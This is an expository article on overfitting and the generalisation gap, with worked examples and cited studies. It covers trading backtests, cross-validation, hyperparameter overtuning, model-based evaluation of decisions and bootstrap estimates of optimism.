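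Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, studied a trader who predicts returns by regression. There are $m$ assets and $p$ signals per asset, so the trader estimates $mp$ coefficients from $T$ days of data and then holds more of the assets with higher predicted returns. Let $S$ be the average daily profit that the true coefficients would earn. Then

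$$\text{average profit in-sample} = S + \frac{mp}{T}, \qquad \text{average profit out-of-sample} = S.$$

Errors in the coefficients don't lower the average profit on new data, because they are as likely to help as to hurt. They do lead the trader into positions that carry risk and earn nothing, which shows up in the denominator of the Sharpe ratio:

$$\text{out-of-sample Sharpe} \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{\,2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Gamma^2) + \big(1+\frac{p+1}{T-p-1}\big)S + \frac{mp}{T-p-1}\,}}.$$

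Here $\Gamma$ is a matrix that describes how predictable returns truly are, and its trace is $S$. Without estimation error, the expression under the root would be $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Gamma^2)+S$. The in-sample ratio has $S+mp/T$ in the numerator and a longer variance formula in the denominator. These ratios are daily, while the results below are annual.

Jacquier and colleagues' main test used prices of 12 commodity futures from 1998 to 2023. The momentum signals were each commodity's Sharpe ratio over the past five days, one year and five years. The full model uses every signal to predict every commodity and adds a constant for each commodity, which takes 444 coefficients. A pooled version uses the same three weights for all commodities. They fitted the full model to the real prices, simulated thousands of artificial histories from it, and ran both versions on the simulations and the real data.

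| Data and model | In-sample Sharpe | Out-of-sample Sharpe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 444 coefficients | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Simulated, 3 coefficients | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Real, 444 coefficients | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Real, 3 coefficients | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In the simulations, fitting the full model to ten years of data inflates its average daily profit by 444/2,520, or about 0.18. Applying the formulas to the table gives a true average of only 0.10 or 0.11, so about three fifths of the in-sample profit was fitted noise. The formulas also give a ratio of about 5 for someone who knew the true coefficients, so fitting both overstated performance and reduced true performance by a large amount.

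Jacquier and colleagues conclude that traders should prefer simpler models wherever possible. Their real data support this, but the 0.2 difference in out-of-sample Sharpe ratio is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Their simulations favour the full model, whose Sharpe ratio fell by more than five points on new data but was still five times the pooled model's. The simulated market was unrealistically easy to predict because its coefficients came from a model that had itself fitted noise in the real prices. In that market, the extra coefficients captured patterns that persisted in new data. The pooled model had the smaller gap in both cases, so the size of the gap is not enough to decide which model to trade.

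### A guarantee for every candidate at once

The formulas so far describe an average gap. Learning theory also has guarantees that hold with high probability, whatever the data look like. The simplest covers a list of $K$ candidates whose loss on any observation lies between 0 and 1. For one candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average loss on $n$ independent observations is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of $K$ candidates is off by that much is at most $K$ times as large. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's sample loss is within

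$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true loss. Since this covers all the candidates, it covers the winner, however the choice was made. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.023, against 0.014 for a single candidate. If the candidates were independent and equally good, each right half the time, the winner would be flattered by about 0.016 on average, so the guarantee is not very loose here.

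The formula becomes useless for large models. A computer stores each parameter with a limited number of digits, so even a neural network has finitely many possible settings. With a million parameters of 32 bits each, $K$ is $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$. With 50,000 training examples, the formula then guarantees only that the true error is within about 15 of the training error, though neither can exceed 1.

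More refined bounds of the same type have a similar problem, because they limit the gap for every setting the network could take. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks could fit their training images perfectly even when the labels were random, so some settings memorise the training data. The same kind of network, trained on real labels, predicted new images well. A bound that covers the memorising settings has to allow for a very large gap, so it is a poor guide to the gap for the setting that training finds.

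### Models that fit everything and still predict

Efron's optimism fails here for a different reason. It equals $2\sigma^2$ for every model that reproduces the training outcomes exactly. As Patil and colleagues point out, it therefore can't distinguish a model whose predictions vary smoothly between the training points from one whose predictions swing wildly.

Error on new data can fall again once a regression has more inputs than observations. Patil and colleagues fitted 100 observations with anywhere from 1 to 300 inputs. Beyond 100 inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and their method chose the set with the smallest total size. The error on new data peaked near 100 inputs and then fell, and the model that predicted best had more inputs than observations. With more inputs, the model can fit the noise using smaller weights, which disturb its predictions elsewhere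 less. Belkin and colleagues made this pattern, called double descent, widely known in 2019, although physicists had described it by 1989.

Extra parameters can therefore help, depending on which of the perfect fits the method picks. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a flexible model generalises when it mildly favours simple solutions and departs from them only as far as needed to fit the data. Wilson's example is a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that grows with each higher power. It fits simple data with a simple curve and can still fit pure noise exactly.

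The same idea turns the useless guarantee into a useful one. Before seeing the data, we give each candidate $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with weights that add up to at most one and are larger for simpler candidates. The bound for the chosen candidate then contains $\ln(1/P(h))$ in place of $\ln K$, so the length of the list no longer matters. For a network, $P(h)$ can be larger the fewer bits it takes to describe the trained version. If a million-parameter network compresses to 8,000 bits, the bound with 50,000 examples guarantees an error within about 0.24 of the training error, instead of 15. Wilson cites a 2022 result in which Lotfi and colleagues used this approach to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters on a standard set of images.

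Researchers are less sure why training finds simple solutions. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, which tends towards solutions with small weights, and to the network's design, which favours simple functions. Wilson doubts that the algorithm is essential, because researchers have obtained competitive networks by drawing random weights until some fit the training data. On this view, simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, especially in larger networks. But Wilson calls the reason an open question.

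*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes two outcomes when a model passes through every noisy training point. In benign overfitting the model still predicts well nearly everywhere, while in tempered overfitting the noise clearly damages its predictions. In the benign case the training error is zero and the error on new data is close to the lowest possible, so almost the whole gap comes from the flattering training error. The equal split therefore fails in the opposite direction from the regression with 95 weights.

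When a model has no training error, the gap equals its error on new data. A network that gets every training example right and 5% of new ones wrong has a gap of five percentage points. A simple classifier with 9% error in training and 10% on new data has a gap of one point, but it makes twice as many mistakes on new data as the network.

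## How the shortfall on new data is measured, and how large it is

An analyst measures the generalisation gap by scoring the chosen candidate on data that played no part in the choice. Such data are scarce, because an observation kept for testing can't also be used for fitting. The usual procedures split the data in different ways, and each has its own bias.

### Holdouts and cross-validation

The simplest procedure is a *holdout*. The analyst sets aside part of the data, often a fifth, makes every choice on the rest, and scores the result once on the part set aside. The score is unbiased for the model it tests, but that model is fitted on less data than the final one, so a holdout makes the method look somewhat worse than it will be. The regression with 20 weights had an expected squared error of 1.25 on new data when fitted on 100 observations. By the same formula, the expected error is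 1.34 with 80 observations and 1.69 with 50.

Noise is usually the bigger problem. If a trader has ten years of prices and keeps the last two for testing, the Sharpe ratio for those two years has a standard error of about 0.71. The standard error is about 0.35 for the other eight years and about 0.79 for the difference between the two ratios, even if nobody selected the strategy. A gap of 0.5 in one backtest could therefore be noise alone, so studies of the gap have to pool many strategies, assets or datasets.

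*K-fold cross-validation* uses every observation for both fitting and testing. With five folds, the analyst splits the data into five parts, fits on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The average of the five scores is less noisy than the score from a single part. Each fit still uses only 80% of the data, so the expected error in the regression is again 1.34, or 1.29 with ten folds. *Repeated cross-validation* runs the whole procedure several times with new random divisions and averages the results. This reduces the noise from how the data are divided, but not the noise from the sample itself, which all the repeats share.

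### A test set that helps to choose

A holdout score is out-of-sample only for choices made without using the holdout. Suppose someone compares 50 settings of the review classifier on 200 held-out reviews, and all 50 would classify 90% of new reviews correctly. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 50 would score 94.8% on average. In practice the settings get many of the same reviews wrong, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the best would average about 91.5%. Either way, the chosen setting would still classify 90% of new reviews correctly, so its holdout score is too high, as in-sample scores tend to be.

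The same happens to a cross-validation score once someone has used it to pick a setting. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that many analysts do this without realising it. Data preparation also has settings, such as how to fill in missing values. An analyst who tries a few options and keeps the one that scores best has tuned a hyperparameter by hand, and often doesn't report this or allow for it in the evaluation.

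*Nested cross-validation* deals with the problem by repeating the whole choice of setting for each fold. For each of the five parts, the analyst tunes on the other four by a separate cross-validation, then scores the winner on the part left out. With 50 settings and five folds at both levels, the tuning takes 1,250 fits instead of 250. A different setting may win in each outer fold, so the result measures the procedure of tuning and then fitting, not any one setting. It accounts only for choices made inside the loop, so it can't correct for a method of handling missing values that the analyst chose after looking at all the data.

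### Walk-forward testing

Random folds imitate trading poorly. They can put Tuesday in the training data and Wednesday in the test data, although the two days share much of the same news, and they let a trader use prices from 2022 to choose a lookback window for 2018. In *walk-forward testing*, the trader chooses each window using only earlier data. The trader chooses a window on years one to five, tests it on year six, chooses again on years one to six, tests the new choice on year seven, and so on. Ten years of prices then give five years of test results, which the trader joins into one record.

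The early choices use less data than the trader has today, which biases the record slightly downwards. The record is also noisy, since it covers only five years of a single history. If the trader tries several schedules for re-choosing the window and keeps the most profitable one, the record becomes in-sample performance again.

Even a single untouched holdout of old prices may have influenced a strategy's design. The Economist's *False Hope* (2015) points out that researchers know what happened in the past and may design their strategies around it, for instance by avoiding bank shares in 2007 and 2008. A trader who includes a twelve-month window because published research recommended it has also indirectly used the years the research covered. Campbell Harvey, a finance researcher quoted in the article, says the only true test is to wait and see whether the strategy works in future.

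### Why the gap needs the level beside it

Suppose two methods of choosing a lookback window give these Sharpe ratios:

| Method | In-sample | Out-of-sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

B's gap is a tenth of A's only because its forecast is lower. Trading on B's choice earns the same return per unit of risk as trading on A's.

Any correction that lowers the in-sample figure shrinks the gap without improving out-of-sample results, and this includes the bootstrap estimates of optimism that statisticians use to correct that figure. Stating the gap as a percentage doesn't help either, as A loses 83% of its ratio and B only 33%. A comparison of methods, such as bootstrap quantile selection and plain optimisation, therefore has to give the out-of-sample level as well as the gap. If only one is available, the level is more useful.

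### Decisions whose alternatives nobody sees

Testing a lookback window on new prices is easy in one respect, because a small trader's choice of window doesn't change the prices. For many other decisions, the outcomes of the options not chosen are unknown. For example, an agency that sends a refugee to one city never learns whether that person would have found work in another, so its held-out records contain outcomes only for the placements it made. Researchers often fill in the missing outcomes with a predictive model and use the predictions to estimate how much better a new rule would do. This is called model-based evaluation.

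For *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) searched *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 for articles in which researchers estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the gain. They found 55, of which 53 used model-based evaluation. In 35 of those, the researchers used the same fitted model to choose the decision and to evaluate it. The usual defence was that the model predicted accurately (25 articles) or gave stable results (19). Only nine articles reported a confidence interval for the gain, and none allowed for the effect of the optimisation.

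To correct for this, an analyst can choose a treatment with a model fitted on one half of the data and evaluate it with a model fitted on the other half. Bastani and colleagues show that this can fail even when the data come from random treatment and the model is accurate. In their example, a treatment can have any dose from 0 to 1. Suppose the outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at dose 0 to 100 at dose 0.99, then falls in a straight line to 0 at dose 1. Past doses are random and evenly spread, and data are plentiful. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin.

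The fitted line has a slope of 99.5 and explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. It peaks at dose 1, where it predicts 99.5, so the analyst picks that dose. The true outcome there is 0, while doses picked at random would average 50. Evaluating the choice with a second line fitted to separate data gives the same wrong answer, because the two lines are identical. The error comes from the shape of the model, not noise, so it recurs in every sample. It is confined to about 1% of the doses, so it hardly affects average accuracy, but the highest prediction falls among those doses.

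The predicted gain can also be too high even when the model family contains the truth. In another of the paper's examples, an agency has sent almost all refugees to city B and a few to city A. Employment prospects depend on one personal characteristic $x$, with strength $b$, and not on the city. The agency can't tell from its records whether $x$ matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The fitted model then predicts that people with low $x$ would do better in A, and that assigning people accordingly would bring an average gain of about $0.2b$, when the true gain is zero. The model's prediction error on the historical mix of placements is tiny, because almost nobody was sent to A.

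Bastani and colleagues also simulated a resettlement programme with 43 locations, modelled on a real American one. They built it so that no assignment could raise expected employment as long as every location was full. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 more. Evaluating these placements with the models gave estimated gains of around 60%, compared with 22–75% in published work on real refugees. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, gave the most inflated figures, but other models gave more inflated figures under other simulation settings.

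The simulation shows that the evaluation would produce similar estimates whether or not the gains existed, so the published gains could still be real. One research team has since re-estimated its published gains without relying on predicted outcomes. The usual way to do this is *inverse probability weighting*, which counts only the people whose actual placement matches the one the new rule would have made, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. It is unbiased when the placement probabilities are known, but with 43 locations few placements match, and in the simulation its estimates varied too much to be useful.

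### How often tuning ends on a worse setting

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provided early evidence on how much harm reusing a test set does. Competitors can submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public test set, while a separate private set decides the final ranking. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in over a hundred competitions. They found little sign of substantial overfitting, and attributed poor results on new data more to changes in the data than to overuse of the test set.

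Later studies give a less comfortable picture for small datasets. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs. In each run, someone had tried many hyperparameter settings on one dataset and recorded both the validation error and the error on a separate test set. The leader at any moment is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. Writing $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_T$ for the settings in the order tried and $\lambda^*_t$ for the leader after $t$ of them, the three measures at the end of a run are

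$$\text{overtuning} = \text{test}(\lambda^*_T) - \min_{t\le T}\,\text{test}(\lambda^*_t),$$

$$\text{meta-overfitting} = \text{test}(\lambda^*_T) - \text{val}(\lambda^*_T),$$

$$\text{test regret} = \text{test}(\lambda^*_T) - \min_{t\le T}\,\text{test}(\lambda_t).$$

Meta-overfitting is the generalisation gap for hyperparameters, and test regret is regret with the tried settings as the candidates. Overtuning is the part of the regret that the analyst could have avoided by stopping the search at a better moment. Invented figures for a run of four settings show how they differ:

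| Setting | Validation error | Test error | Leader when tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | yes |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.28 | yes |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.26 | no |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.29 | yes |

The search ends on setting 4. Meta-overfitting is 0.29 − 0.24 = 0.05. Test regret is 0.29 − 0.26 = 0.03, because setting 3 did best on the test set. Overtuning is only 0.29 − 0.28 = 0.01, because setting 3 never led and is left out of the comparison. To compare runs, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement by any leader over the first setting, here 0.33 − 0.28 = 0.05, which gives a relative overtuning of 0.2. They call overtuning severe when this value is above 1, which means that the search ended on a setting that did worse on the test set than the one it started with.

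About 60% of the runs had no overtuning. About another 10% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement, and about 10% had severe overtuning. The shares varied widely between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had overtuning and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no leader beat the first setting by more than 0.001 on the test set, because dividing by such a small improvement would make relative overtuning meaningless. Severe overtuning occurred in 10% of the remaining runs, or about 6% of all runs. Tuning may have done harm in a larger share, because the excluded group contains every run in which the first setting was the best of all the leaders, however bad the final choice was.

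To study what makes overtuning more likely, Schneider and colleagues used 14,400 runs from one collection, each with 500 randomly chosen settings. The runs covered ten classification problems, four learning algorithms and three ways of scoring predictions. After tuning, the model was refitted on all the data with the chosen setting, so differences in the regret come only from the choice of setting. The table gives the average effect of better validation and of more data, with the odds calculated from their regression coefficients.

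| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Gap (meta-overfitting) | Test regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one holdout | × 0.75 | −0.020 | −0.006 |
| Five-fold, repeated five times, instead of one holdout | × 0.62 | −0.028 | −0.007 |
| 1,000 observations instead of 500 | × 0.76 | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| 5,000 observations instead of 500 | × 0.53 | −0.026 | −0.010 |

Both remedies help, but they reduce the gap much more than the regret. Repeated cross-validation reduces the gap by 0.028 and the regret by 0.007, so about three quarters of the narrowing comes from a more accurate score rather than a better choice of parameters. Repeating the cross-validation improves the choice only a little over running it once, and takes five times as much computation.

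Longer searches overtune more often. The odds of overtuning rise to more than twice their initial level by about the 380th setting and then level off. A longer search can still end with a lower error. In an illustration from the paper, a search over ten settings overtunes by 0.02 and ends with an error of 0.22, while a search that tries only one setting has no overtuning by definition but ends with an error of 0.35.

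Drawing a new random split of the data for each setting, instead of reusing one split, had mixed effects. Over all runs, it made overtuning slightly more common. For a single holdout scored by ROC AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and the regret by 0.006, but widened the gap by 0.055. A wider gap is expected, because fresh splits make the settings' errors less correlated. The gap was therefore a misleading measure of the method here, since it widened even though the chosen settings were better.

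Schneider and colleagues also review a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues that shows the same pattern on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting, had a wider gap than random search but slightly better test performance.

### Backtests against live results

A backtest is a simulation of a trading strategy on past prices. Banks use backtests to sell rule-based strategies, and the returns a strategy earns once it is live are strictly new data. In 2017, Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez published the best-known comparison of backtested and live performance. It covered 215 strategies from 15 investment banks, with an average of 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live trading. According to LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, a drop of nearly three quarters.

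Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that only 18 of Suhonen and colleagues' 215 strategies did better live than in the backtest, and that 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio. The 2008 financial crisis explains little of this, since the median fall in Sharpe ratio was still 62% when the researchers compared only the three years before and after each launch. The fall was 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. This is consistent with extra parameters fitting noise, though designers of complex strategies may also have tried more versions.

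Strategies that fail tend to disappear from such samples. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports a 90% fall in the Sharpe ratio for strategies that banks had retired and a 73% fall for those still running. It also reports that investors typically allow for a fall of only 50%.

Overfitting causes only part of the fall, because markets also change. In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) examined 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, using data supplied by Liu's employer, an asset manager. Before trading costs, and with returns rescaled to a volatility of 10% a year, the average strategy earned 4.1% in the last backtested year and 1.0% in the first live year. These returns are equivalent to Sharpe ratios of about 0.41 and 0.10.

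Liu attributes much of the fall to timing. Institutions launch a type of strategy after it has done unusually well, and the good conditions then fade. Strategies improved by about 0.8 percentage points when launched after the weakest conditions for their type, and fell by about 4.5 points when launched after the strongest. Choosing a launch date when the record looks good is also a form of selection, but correcting for the number of parameters would not account for it.

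The regressions support this account less clearly. Among strategies of the same type launched in the same year, conditions before launch did not predict the size of the fall. When Liu measures each strategy against its peers, the relationship is strong and the coefficient is positive. Because Liu defines the change as live minus backtested performance, this suggests that strategies launched in good conditions fell less, but Liu interprets it as a larger fall.

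Better evidence that searching causes part of the shortfall comes from Quantopian, a website where users wrote and tested trading algorithms. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of new data. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio. A low figure is expected even for a good predictor, because a Sharpe ratio from six months of data has a standard error of about 1.4. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results.

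### The probability of backtest overfitting

Live results take years to arrive, but Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed a way to estimate from past data how often picking the best backtest goes wrong. They consider ordinary holdouts unreliable for investment backtests. The *pbo* documentation for the software package fynance describes the steps. The trader divides the history into 16 consecutive blocks and considers all 12,870 ways of assigning eight to an in-sample half and eight to an out-of-sample half. For each split, the trader picks the candidate with the best in-sample score and notes its out-of-sample rank among all the candidates.

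With ten lookback windows, a window that beats eight of the other nine has a relative rank $r$ of 9/11, or 0.82. The software converts this to $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, which is positive when the chosen window ranks in the better half and negative when it ranks in the worse half. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which this value is zero or below. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if this share exceeds 5%, according to *Backtesting and Validation*.

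If differences in the in-sample scores are pure luck, the winner is as likely to land in the worse half as in the better one, so the probability is about 50%. This is true of ten worthless windows and of ten equally profitable ones, where picking the wrong one does no harm. If nine windows lose a lot of money and the tenth reliably loses a little, the probability is close to zero, but the trader should still not trade. Because the probability measures only ranking, it should be reported with the out-of-sample level, as the gap should. Calculating it also requires the returns of every candidate the trader tried, including the discarded ones, which an outside investor rarely has.

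## What resampling a dataset shows and what it misses

The probability of backtest overfitting is estimated by cutting one history into blocks and recombining them in many ways. The bootstrap, which Efron introduced in 1979, also reuses a single dataset. It draws observations at random, with replacement, to build artificial datasets of the same size, then recomputes the score on each. The spread of these scores is a good guide to how much a score would vary from sample to sample, but their centre depends on the original sample.

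### The procedure on three observations

Suppose a strategy returned −3%, 6% and 12% in three successive years, an average of 5%. A *bootstrap resample* consists of three draws from these returns with replacement, so a year can appear two or three times or not at all. There are 27 equally likely sequences of draws. Order doesn't affect an average, so they reduce to ten different resamples:

| Returns drawn | Average | Chance |
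|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, −3 | −3 | 1/27 |
| −3, −3, 6 | 0 | 3/27 |
| −3, −3, 12 | 2 | 3/27 |
| −3, 6, 6 | 3 | 3/27 |
| −3, 6, 12 | 5 | 6/27 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 1/27 |
| −3, 12, 12 | 7 | 3/27 |
| 6, 6, 12 | 8 | 3/27 |
| 6, 12, 12 | 10 | 3/27 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 1/27 |

The standard deviation of these averages, 3.6 points, is the bootstrap estimate of the standard error. In the table, seven of the 27 sequences average 2% or less, so the 25% quantile is 2%.

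The textbook formula for the standard error gives 4.4 points. Efron and Gong (1983) point out in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* that, for an average, the bootstrap figure is always the textbook figure multiplied by $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. This makes it about 18% smaller with three observations but only half a percent smaller with 100.

Even 15 observations have more than 77 million different resamples, so a computer draws a few hundred or a few thousand instead of listing them all. Efron and Gong did this for 15 American law schools, where the correlation between entering students' average test scores and their average grades was 0.776. The standard deviation of the correlation across 1,000 resamples was 0.127, compared with about 0.115 from a formula that assumes normally distributed data. The bootstrap needs no such formula, so the same program works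 for a correlation, a Sharpe ratio or any other score. In Efron and Gong's simulations, 128 resamples estimated a standard error almost as accurately as 512. Extreme quantiles need more resamples, because few fall in the tails.

### Keeping neighbouring days together

Drawing single days at random scrambles their order. This breaks up the clusters that volatile days tend to form and can change a strategy's maximum drawdown, which depends on the order of its returns. A *block bootstrap* therefore draws runs of consecutive days and joins them until the artificial history is as long as the real one.

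The *stationary bootstrap*, which Politis and Romano proposed in 1994, uses blocks of random length. *Estimating the out-of-sample predictive ability of trading rules*, by Hambuckers and Heuchenne, describes how the computer builds an artificial history by first copying a randomly chosen day. It then copies the following day with probability 0.9 or jumps to a new random day with probability 0.1. It repeats this step until the history is full, returning to the start of the record if it reaches the end. The blocks average ten days, a length that Hambuckers and Heuchenne chose partly by trial and error.

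The average block length controls how much of the dependence between days the resamples keep. With an average of ten days, two neighbouring days in a resample were also neighbours in the record about 90% of the time, but two days 20 places apart belong to the same block only 12% of the time. Longer blocks keep more of the dependence, but the record contains fewer distinct blocks, so the resamples tend to vary less than real histories would.

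No block length suits every purpose, so researchers often try several. *Dynamic Scenario-Based Portfolio Optimization for Multi-Asset ETFs* (2026) repeats its portfolio comparisons at average block lengths of 10, 20 and 40 trading days. With more than one asset, each block also has to cover the same dates for all of them to preserve the correlation between their returns. *Neural Network Approach to Portfolio Optimization with Leverage Constraints* (2023) therefore draws stock and bond returns together.

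### A lucky score stays lucky

The resampled averages in the table have a mean of exactly 5%, the average of the three observed years. This would be so whether the strategy's true average return were 5%, 1% or −10%, because the resamples contain nothing except the three observed years. In general, the resampled scores of a fixed candidate spread around its in-sample score, not around its true value. With $\hat V^*(\theta)$ for the score on a resample, the total error is

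$$\hat V^*(\theta) - V(\theta) = \underbrace{\hat V^*(\theta)-\hat V(\theta)}_{\text{resampling noise}} + \underbrace{\hat V(\theta)-V(\theta)}_{\text{luck of the original sample}}.$$

Resampling noise differs from one resample to the next and averages out, but the chance error in the original sample is the same in all of them, so drawing more resamples can't reduce it.

A resampled score contains two errors, one from sampling the original data and one from resampling it. They are about the same size, so the score has twice the variance of an ordinary one around the true value. *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2014) shows the consequence for a standard significance test. When there is no real effect, the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time on the original data and 17% of the time on a resample of it.

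The three-month lookback window from earlier has an in-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.90 and a true ratio of 0.40. With ten years of data, its resampled ratios centre on about 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Even their 25% quantile is about 0.70, far above the true ratio, and only about 5% of the resamples fall below 0.40. Any method that chooses by a quantile of resampled performance uses scores like these.

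### Estimating optimism

The bootstrap can still estimate how much a fitting procedure flatters itself, because a resample stands in roughly the same relation to the original dataset as that dataset does to the unlimited data. For the resamples, the original dataset plays the part of the truth, and we can observe it. Efron and Gong's method runs the whole procedure again on each resample, then scores the result both on the resample and on the original data. With $\hat\theta^{*b}$ for the candidate that the procedure picks on resample $b$ out of $B$, the estimated optimism is the average difference:

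$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[\hat V^{*b}\big(\hat\theta^{*b}\big)-\hat V\big(\hat\theta^{*b}\big)\Big].$$

Subtracting it from the in-sample performance gives the corrected estimate. For an error rate, the analyst reverses the signs and adds the correction.

Efron and Gong's example is a rule for predicting which of 155 hepatitis patients would die. Three rounds of significance tests had reduced 19 medical measurements to four. The resulting rule misclassified 21 of the 133 patients with complete data on those four, an error rate of 15.8%. Repeating all three rounds of selection on each of 500 resamples gave an estimate that this rate was 4.5 points too low, for a corrected rate of 20.3%. The selection was also unstable: each of the four chosen measurements was selected in only 35% to 59% of the resamples, and no other measurement was selected in more than half. Methods that choose by voting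 across resamples use this kind of information.

The bootstrap estimate of optimism tends to be too low. In one of Efron and Gong's simulations, with 14 observations and five predictors, the true optimism averaged 18.4 points. The bootstrap estimates averaged 10.3 points and the cross-validation estimates 17.0, but the cross-validation estimates varied about three times as much. The typical error in estimating each simulated dataset's actual optimism was about 14.5 points for both methods, compared with 20.9 with no correction.

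The bias arises because the resample used to fit the rule overlaps with the data used to test it. A given observation is missing from a resample of size $n$ with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which is close to 0.368 unless $n$ is very small. The other observations, about 63.2% of the total, appear at least once, so the rule is tested on data it was fitted to. Scoring the rule only on the missing observations removes the overlap but biases the score in the other direction, because a rule fitted on 63.2% of the distinct observations does worse than one fitted on all of them.

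Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, proposed a compromise, the .632 estimator:

$$\text{error} = 0.368\times\text{training error} + 0.632\times\text{error on the missing observations}.$$

The .632 estimator fails when a model fits its training data perfectly. Suppose the outcomes are coin flips and the model memorises them. The training error is 0 and the error on observations left out of the resample is 50%, so the estimator gives 31.6% when the true error is 50%. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) corrected this with the .632+ estimator, which gives the left-out error more weight as overfitting gets worse. The weight becomes $0.632/(1-0.368J)$, where $J$ measures overfitting from 0 to 1. $J$ is the left-out error minus the training error, divided by the value this difference would have if the predictors were useless. For the coin flips, $J$ and the weight are both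 1, so the estimate is 50%.

Hambuckers and Heuchenne adapted the idea to trading rules. They first fit a model of how the average and volatility of returns depend on recent days. The residuals, the parts of the returns that the model doesn't explain, behave roughly like independent draws. They build an artificial training history from resampled residuals and an artificial validation history from the residuals that the resample missed. They then find the rule's best parameters on the training history, score them on the validation history, and use the average score over many resamples as the estimate. If no model fits the returns, they use the stationary bootstrap instead.

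The test used 250 simulated histories from each of three market models and eleven kinds of trading rule. A conventional holdout chose parameters on 1,000 days and tested them on the next 500. The bootstrap used only the first 1,000 days, yet the mean squared error of its estimates was between 43.2% and 93.9% lower, and 80.7% lower on average. Those estimates used only the validation histories, while a version with .632 weights reduced the error by 63.9% on average. The comparison favours the bootstrap because the model behind the resamples always had the same form as the simulated market, which no trader can be sure of with real prices.

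Almost all the rules were profitable in-sample on daily prices for IBM, Microsoft and the Dow Jones index from 2002 to 2014. On the validation histories, the average return was below the interest rate for eight of the eleven rules for IBM, all eleven for Microsoft and nine for the Dow. None of the rules beat holding the asset.

### The best of several near-tied candidates

The bootstrap works for averages and for scores that change smoothly as the data change, but it can fail for a maximum. The simplest example is the largest observation in a sample, which analysts can use to estimate an upper limit. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) gives a short proof that the bootstrap fails in this case. About 63% of resamples contain the largest observation and so have the same maximum as the original sample, whereas a fresh sample would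 practically never repeat it. *moonboot* (2024), a guide to a software package for such problems, uses the same example and contrasts it with the average, for which the ordinary bootstrap works.

Choosing the best candidate causes a related problem when candidates tie. If one candidate is clearly ahead, a small change in its score changes the best score by the same amount, and small changes in the other scores have no effect. At a tie, raising either score raises the best score, but lowering only one leaves it unchanged. The maximum therefore has a kink at ties, and the ordinary bootstrap is reliable only for functions without kinks, a result that Berman and colleagues take from *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014).

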